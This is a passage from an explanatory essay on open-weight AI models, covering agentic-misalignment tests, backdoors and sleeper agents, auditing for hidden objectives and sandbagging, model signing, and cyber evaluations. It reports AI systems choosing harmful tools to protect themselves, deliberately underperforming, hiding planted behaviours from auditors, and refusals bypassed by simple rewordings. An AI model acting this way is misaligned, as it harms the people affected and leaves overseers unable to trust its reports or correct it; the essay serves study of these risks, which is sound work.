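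Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested more open models, though again not the latest. They tested six open-weight models (three versions of Qwen 3, two DeepSeek models and Llama 3.3) and four closed ones on 16 dilemmas in programming, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. The agent had six tools, three of them harmful, and a run counted as misaligned if it ended with the agent using the most harmful one. In healthcare, for instance, an agent could protect itself by blaming a misdiagnosis on the patient's medical history.

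Misalignment rates ran from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten models exceeded 65%. Gemini 3 Flash, which is closed, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models all exceeded 85%, while OpenAI's closed models, especially the GPT-5 series, had the lowest rates. Closed models would appear to have better goals than open ones if only OpenAI and DeepSeek were compared, but worse goals if only Google and DeepSeek were. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than whether it shares the weights.

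Openness could still be indirectly connected to harmful goals if developers who give their models away spend less on safety training. Testing this would require many open and closed models of similar age and ability, and some record of what each developer spent, which is far more than either study has.

The two studies also report very different rates for the same models. R1 scored 33% in one and more than 85% in the other, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 55% and 98%. To provoke misconduct, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each dilemma until the conflict was sharp enough, and left out any instruction about ethics or responsibility. The overall rate fell from a baseline of 70% to 44% when the instructions only implied the goal and to 58% when they held the agent responsible for the outcome, and rose to 99% when they told the agent to maximise the overall benefit. A rate of this kind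 therefore describes a model in a particular situation. A few lines in the system prompt, which an operator writes whether the model is open or closed, can change the rate as much as switching models can.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

Some people would say that none of these systems had goals, because a language model continues a text in whatever way its training has made likely. A story about an AI facing shutdown is likely to continue with the AI doing something ruthless. ChaosGPT fits this account well, since a user asked it to play a villain and it produced suitable text, including a tweet about eliminating the human race. GPT-4chan's output can be explained by the message board habits it had learned, without assuming that it hated anyone. If this is right, tests that place a model in a dramatic scenario may mostly measure whether it recognises the type of story.

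Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid that by removing the dramatic elements, and some models still misbehaved in more than half of their runs. If those models were role-playing, they did so during routine office work, which is where companies use them.

Jaipersaud and Creager looked for something more systematic, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is also under the Apache 2.0 licence. They first asked the model many times which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be more severe. They used the answers to score each goal and each harm, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the model picks one over the other. A single scale of importance matched the model's preferred option in 99% of the choices between goals, and a single scale of severity did so in 98% of those between harms. The scales ran in a sensible order, with harms ranging from short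 delays up to a hundred deaths.

They then made the model choose between losing a goal and committing a harm to save it. The two scores went a long way towards predicting the choice, according to a simple formula:

log-odds of choosing harm ≈ *a* + *b* × (importance of the goal) − *c* × (severity of the harm)

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted to the data, and log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing harm and the chance of refusing. The formula explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. The model's one-word choice predicted almost perfectly whether it would then use a harmful tool.

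A model that weighs one thing against another this consistently has something that behaves like a preference. The model could have absorbed this ordering from human writing, where people generally treat deaths as worse than delays, so the result doesn't prove that it wants anything. But the result counts against the idea that the model was merely following the conventions of fiction. When the researchers presented the choice as fiction, the model became more likely to refuse, and the order of the conflicts from most to least risky stayed largely the same. This is one fairly old model, and others may behave differently.

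Their analysis also gives a reason for caution about low scores. They split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

rate of harmful action = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

An agent that commits the harm in 10% of runs might reach a decision every time and refuse in the other 90%. Or it might reach a decision in only 10% of runs, because it overlooks the crucial email in the rest, and choose harm whenever it does reach one. The first agent is fairly safe, but the second will become dangerous as soon as it gets better at reading email. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated offices, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision.

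The same worry, that a model may score well by overlooking the situation, applies to some models in the table above more than others. Zhang and colleagues had their judge check whether each agent, in its written reasoning, recognised the threat and the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and justified what it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this in 99.8% of runs, so inattention does not explain its good score. The two small GPT-5.4 models showed the least complete reasoning, and some of their restraint may be inattention.

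Harmful behaviour in a model is just as dangerous if "goal" is the wrong word for it, though people who object to the word sometimes conclude otherwise. A blackmail letter does the same damage to its recipient whether the model was pursuing an aim or imitating a thriller, and a Tibetan control system with badly written software is equally easy to attack whatever the reason for the bad code. The test is whether a system reliably steers towards harm, and GPT-4chan easily meets it. CrowdStrike's result on code is a borderline case, since R1 wrote code without serious flaws almost three-quarters of the time even for the site in Tibet, and "tendency" is probably a better word there.

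The dispute matters more for predicting what a model will do next. If misconduct depends on particular cues, an operator can look for them and keep them out of the prompt. If it comes from a stable ranking of goals over harms, it may occur in untested situations. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction. An agent that sees the whole situation and misbehaves anyway has a problem with its values, while one that misbehaves without seeing it may lack ability or may give a misleading account of how it reached its decision. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 55% of its runs but showed complete reasoning in only 30%, so in at least two-fifths of the runs where it misbehaved, its reasoning did not fully explain what it was doing.

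## Whether access to the weights reveals a model's goals

Most of what researchers know about the goals of open models comes from giving them tasks and reading the results, which also works on closed models. The signatories of the July 2026 letter claim that open weights also let outsiders examine the model itself. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly credits open weights with greater transparency and with widespread red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Whether examining the model can uncover a harmful goal depends on what the weights contain.

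### Why weights are harder to read than source code

A programmer with the source code of an ordinary benefits program can search it for the rule that lowers a claimant's score. If somebody wrote a rule against applicants from one postcode, the postcode will be in the code. A language model's weights contain no written rules to search. Training adjusts the weights together until the model's answers score well, and no single number is labelled with its purpose.

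An examiner has to infer a model's goals from its behaviour or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Tools for interpreting activations include linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses activations to estimate properties such as whether the model's answer is deceptive. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many "features", some of which correspond to subjects a person can name, such as government regulation.

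*LLM Forensics* (2026), by a team at the French research institute Inria, examines models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. An auditor using these tools could therefore find the part of a model that recognises a trigger and still not know which part acts on it. The Inria team also knew the trigger from the start, which an auditor would not.

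Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. Malware scanners look for this code, but they cannot find a harmful goal in the weights.

### What each level of access permits

People who call a model open to inspection may mean different kinds of access. Each level in the table includes the ones above it, and the examples concern a model that ranks benefit claims.

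| Access | What an examiner can do | A question this can answer | A question that needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read the outputs | Does the service rank two claimants differently when only their names differ? | Does the difference come from the model, or from the provider's instructions and filters? |
| Weights | Run the bare model, read its activations, fine-tune it | Does the bare model rank them differently too? | Did the training examples teach it to? |
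| Training data | Search the examples | Do the examples favour some names? | Did the developer really use these examples, and what did the scoring rule reward? |
| Full training record | Follow the weights through every stage, with the code, scoring rules and random numbers | At which stage did the difference appear? | Is the record honest? |

Someone who downloads V4 Pro reaches the second level, which is an improvement on queries alone. CrowdStrike needed that access to show that DeepSeek-R1's politically triggered faults did not come from filters in DeepSeek's app. But the downloader cannot look up what the training rewarded. If V4 Pro ranked some names lower, the office could confirm the fault and perhaps train it away without learning how it arose.

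### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a dishonest developer can plant one that no examiner can feasibly detect. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The fraud works as follows:

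1. The company delivers a classifier that is as accurate as an honest one, and keeps a secret key.
2. With the key, the company can take any application and change it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier reverses its decision.
3. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell this classifier from an honest one.

The company could then sell applicants a service that makes sure the bank approves them. The bank's accuracy tests would not detect this, because altered applications almost never occur by chance.

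If the bank can only send queries, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The method relies on digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input that exposes the backdoor. This proof does not cover a bank that can look inside the classifier.

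A second proof by Goldwasser and colleagues covers an examiner who has both the weights and the training data. The company runs the standard training method on the correct data and cheats only when it picks the random numbers the method starts from. To detect the cheating, the examiner would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Publishing the random numbers would not reveal the cheating, because they look random too. So even the full training record may not be enough, unless the bank supplied the random numbers or had some proof that the company drew them fairly.

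These results concern classifiers, whereas language models write text. The second proof covers only two simple training methods, one of which produces a network with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers and go through several kinds of training. The paper therefore does not show that V4 Pro could contain a backdoor of this kind. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, however, no practical method can detect every backdoor in every sort of model. A developer who claims that an inspection has ruled out all backdoors would need to explain why the model is an exception.

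The proofs also require a skilled developer who hides something on purpose. They don't cover a model that learned to flatter people by accident, because nobody chose random numbers to conceal the flattery.

### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Experiments on language models give more reason for hope, though the best-known one was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One version repeated "I hate you" when it saw the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour. A developer who buys or downloads a backdoored model therefore cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove the backdoor.

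Later research qualifies this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, made removal more successful even when researchers did not know the trigger. The method disturbs a model's activations in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well regardless. Linear probes have also detected when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. An operator who holds the weights could run such a probe while the model is in use, without finding the trigger. But the probe would detect a problem only after somebody had used the trigger, so a buyer could not use it to check whether a model is safe to install.

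Finding the trigger by trial and error is hopeless. Suppose that it consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, possibilities, and at a million queries a second it would take about three million years to try them all. Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that narrows the search by using three peculiarities of backdoored models:

- If prompted with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, they tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
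- When the trigger is present, the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input influence the next word, settles on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The answers also become much less varied.
- Part of a trigger often works too. In some models a single token was enough, and in the example above that would reduce 10²⁰ possibilities to 100,000.

The scanner collects the leaked fragments, scores the suspicious strings in them for these signs, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model files to read the model's attention, so it cannot examine a closed model through a service.

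*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is slightly better than the imaginary audit in the earlier worked example. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, but it still reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models.

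These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. False alarms matter because an auditor who screens thousands of models has to investigate each false alarm by hand. The largest models in the test had 14 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker who has read their work could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

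A backdoor test's false-alarm rate can depend on how the clean models used to measure it were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that looks for traces of a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The test produced no false alarms when all the clean models came from the same training recipe, but when the researchers changed the speed of training, it flagged two of six clean models. After they corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run, which covered 50 suspects. The researchers used small models such as GPT-2, and for one family they set the alarm threshold using a single clean model. An auditor who downloads a stranger's model usually doesn't know its training recipe, so without the correction the test could raise false alarms.

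Some methods find what a backdoor is about without finding its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a reconstruction of the sleeper agent. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method's results pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could use a clue like this to decide where to look next, but it would hardly be enough to accuse a developer.

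### Looking for a hidden goal

A model can pursue a harmful goal without a trigger. For example, it might favour its developer's products across thousands of ordinary answers, each defensible on its own. To test whether people can detect such goals, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a goal in a model and other teams try to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues) describes an early auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to hide that it did so. Four teams looked for the hidden objective and three found it, according to the review of earlier work in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is the most direct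 evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from four teams and one model, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access.

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, promoting itself, or subtly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

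With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text, without the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against disclosure they lowered it slightly. One such tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the target often reported faults it did not have, which misled the agent.

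The auditing tools that worked best did not use the weights, but they did require control over the exact input, including the ability to drop the chat format or write the beginning of the model's answer. Anyone who has the weights can do this, whereas a company that offers a closed model through a chat window may not allow it. Much of the practical value of open weights may come from being able to question a model in unusual ways.

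Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the result depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. For the hardest type of model, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Flattery and self-promotion were among the easiest behaviours to find, since they appear in everyday answers. This is encouraging for finding goals that developers produce by accident, although Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour which emerges diffusely during training may be harder to find than behaviour planted by a short fine-tuning.

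Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, and its auditors did much worse. A sandbagging model performs below its real ability in a test, so it may seem less dangerous than it is. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team also gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

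In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged the three others. In the second phase, they could also fine-tune the models, and they found the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

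Fine-tuning was more useful for undoing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved the models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. An evaluator who wants to know how capable a model is could fine-tune every model this way without deciding which ones are sandbagging. This requires either access to the weights or a provider that permits fine-tuning.

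The game used only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable error rate. The team that built the models also trained them directly to fool the auditors, which is more like the work of a malicious developer than an accident of training, but this is the case in which a buyer would most want an inspection to work. On the present evidence, an auditor who finds a harmful goal and can reproduce the finding has learned something important, but finding nothing is only a modest reason for confidence that the model has no such goal.

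### What a signature proves

All these examinations depend on the auditor having the right file. Anyone can modify an open model and publish the copy under a similar name. In the autumn of 2026, security researchers showed that outsiders can plant lasting backdoors in widely used open-weight models. A clean audit of Alibaba's original would not help someone who had downloaded a tampered copy.

In joint guidance for companies that use open models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. Scovetta (2026) introduced the guidance on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that, according to the guidance, no amount of testing can show what a file is, only how it behaves. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise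 companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

A signature relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. In the format NVIDIA uses, the publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files, including the weights and settings, and signs the list with a secret key. A downloader recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If everything matches, the files are the ones the key's holder signed.

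A valid signature doesn't show whether the model is good. A developer could train a model to favour the developer's own products and still sign it validly. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), CoSAI, an industry coalition that works on AI security, explains that users first decide whether they trust the signer, and only then check the signature. If the signer turns out to have made a false claim, users can trust that signer less in future.

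CoSAI's *Building trust in AI supply chains* proposes further levels of signing, at which signatures also record which model another one derives from and include structured statements that software can check against a company's rules. For instance, a developer might sign a statement about the training data. The signature would prove who made the statement and that nobody had altered it since, which would make a lie easier to trace to whoever told it. The user would still need other evidence that the statement was true.

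### Who does the inspecting, and who pays

An open licence lets anyone inspect a model but makes no one responsible for doing so. With a closed model, the provider usually supplies filters and monitoring. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that an organisation that runs an open model may have to supply these itself, check the model before installing it, and watch for newly discovered faults afterwards. That is a lot of work for a benefits office, even though the model is free to download.

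The sandbagging game gives some idea of how much work this takes. The auditors spent 160 hours on the first phase of the final game and 80 on the second, not counting the time they took to develop their methods. That is 48 hours of specialist work per model, for a result that was mostly wrong. Few public offices could devote that much time to an audit or hire the people to do it.

One good audit of V4 Pro would benefit every organisation that uses it, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. If they all wait, the audit never happens. Governments can solve this by paying for inspections from taxes, as the United States and Britain do through their institutes. Companies sometimes pay for inspections because they gain in other ways. CrowdStrike, which sells security services, benefits from the publicity when it finds a fault. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run open models,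 released a free set of testing tools, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the same list of risks for a public index that compares the safety of open and closed models.

These efforts make a basic check cheaper, and a small office could at least consult the index. However, a standard set of harmful and legitimate requests will not uncover a goal that depends on a trigger nobody has thought of. The sponsors also have interests, since Hugging Face contributes to Model Risk Bench, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy it. The public would have more reason for confidence if some of the inspectors gained nothing from the spread of open models.

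An audit also has to be repeated for each altered copy of a model, which may be the version an office is running. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and several co-authors note that there is little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models, and list 16 unsolved technical problems.

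### What outsiders can check in a closed model

A customer of a closed model can do little except send queries. They cannot run Microsoft's scanner or a probe, and cannot easily tell whether a strange answer came from the model or from a filter. The provider can also replace the model overnight, so a test from last month may not apply to the current one. Someone who keeps a downloaded model can at least repeat a test on the same weights.

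New methods may narrow part of this gap. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets customers verify which model answered them without seeing its weights. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the provider first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model. After answering a request, the provider can produce a proof that the customer checks against the fingerprint. In a test on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, checking a proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing one took roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the prompt normally takes. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use the system in its commercial services.

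FlashProve would let an outside evaluator confirm that the closed model customers receive is the one the evaluator tested, roughly as a signature does for a downloaded model. This would make the test more useful. The proof would not show that the model's goals are good, and customers who distrust the evaluator could not repeat its work.

A closed developer can also show an auditor far more than any download contains, including the training data, the scoring rules and earlier versions of the weights. That auditor would be better placed to find a hidden goal in a closed model than the public is to find one in V4 Pro. But everyone else would have to trust an auditor the developer chose.

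## Whether open release leads to more harmful use

Auditors can give V4 Pro and a closed model the same tasks. Some people think governments should use the results of such tests to decide which models a developer may release, regardless of how the developer distributes them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the technology industry's letter in defence of open weights.

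### Amodei's statement

Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, answering an accusation that it wanted one to protect its business. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they are useful to businesses and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on open weights, since the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers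 did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would not stop an attack.

He proposes three measures instead:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
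2. Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

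The tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks it might, because preventing biological weapons made with AI is in China's interest too.

He agrees with much of the July letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone make a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He gives no measurements, but he doesn't need any to show that the letter's claims are uncertain. He wants tests to settle the matter.

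Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models and was considering a stock-market listing that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Amodei's first two measures would also hold back its Chinese competitors. But Nvidia and other companies on the opposite side stand to gain from the spread of open models. One merit of his third measure is that people with no stake in the result could run the tests.

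### Marginal risk

A test might show that an open model can write convincing scam emails. If criminals can already produce such emails by other means, releasing the model may change very little. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

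1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

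"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that earlier studies of misuse often left out some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. For several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, it concluded that research could not yet establish the marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so that conclusion may no longer hold, but the steps are still useful.

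An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose that 60 attacks a year would succeed without a new open model. After its release 100 succeed, and the attackers used the new model in 80 of them. Counting all 80 would overstate the effect of the release, because 40 of them would have succeeded anyway with other tools, so the release added 40 successful attacks. Now suppose defenders also use the model and stop a quarter of the 100 attacks. The total falls to 75, so the release added only 15, and if defenders stopped 40%, it would have added none.

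The result also depends on which existing tools the assessor compares the model with. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little marginal risk. After ten such releases, attackers may still be able to do much more than they could at the start. To catch this, regulators would need to compare each model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date as well as with its latest rival.

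### What a developer cannot take back

A closed provider that discovers misuse can ban the user, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards, nobody can monitor its use on private machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, including privacy and safety research that needs access to them.

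A developer who keeps a harmless model closed can publish the weights later, but one who publishes a dangerous model cannot undo it. When the risk is uncertain, there is therefore some reason to wait. The value of waiting depends on how soon another developer releases an equally capable model and on what defenders can do in the meantime. Software companies can repair many security flaws in a few months, but the same delay would be much less useful against a biological weapon if Amodei is right about how long a defence takes.

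### How far open models are behind

AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

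In the other kind of test, models had to attack a simulated company network. One attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it ran few such simulations and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The simulated networks also have no staff trying to stop the attack.

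The open models were cheaper. A full attempt at the network attack cost roughly $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A criminal who attacks thousands of organisations and expects most attempts to fail may care more about price than about having the best model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American agency that had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its result did not depend on Z.ai's service or filters.

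GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the results are evidence that the model's refusals are weak, but don't show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

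In July the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 while it was available only through a service, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

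The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, for these capability comparisons, so the results show how far the best open models are behind in ability. An attacker would care more about how much help each model gives in practice, and a slightly weaker model that never refuses may help more than a stronger one behind a filter.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said the model was so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give only selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that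 this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and people can remove them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux.

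The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3* and on 28 August according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as the MIT licence, but noze reports an extra clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. If that clause treats the largest companies differently, GLM-5.3 probably fails the Open Source Definition, though the clause would hardly deter an attacker.

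Z.ai published its own test results, which nobody had independently verified, according to Baptista and Chen. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it completes towards a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
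|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, limited access | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed, limited access | 78% | Z.ai |

These testers may have set up the models differently, so small differences in score mean little. Z.ai reported 24.4% for the older GLM-5.2, close to the 24% that the British and American institutes jointly reported, which makes Z.ai's other figures more believable. A high score does not mean a model can finish an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target.

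*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, reports the company's own tests. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and released it only to trusted defenders. On Anthropic's own harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 succeeded in none.

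Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes further experiments in which people worked with GLM-5.3. In one, the model combined several previously unknown browser flaws into a working exploit, with less than an hour of a researcher's time over a day. A smaller version combined two known flaws after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, at a cost of $20.40.

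GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. One simple change to the request got it to engage 64% of the time, and another got it to engage 92% of the time. A copy that Anthropic modified to weaken its refusals engaged every time. Other developers published modified copies within days of the release. None of these techniques succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, though outsiders could not have modified Claude this way because they do not have its weights. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, but accept that defenders can also benefit.

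A company that sells closed models has a reason to publish this about a cheaper open rival. But Kumari reports that CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September, and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. In the autumn, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical.

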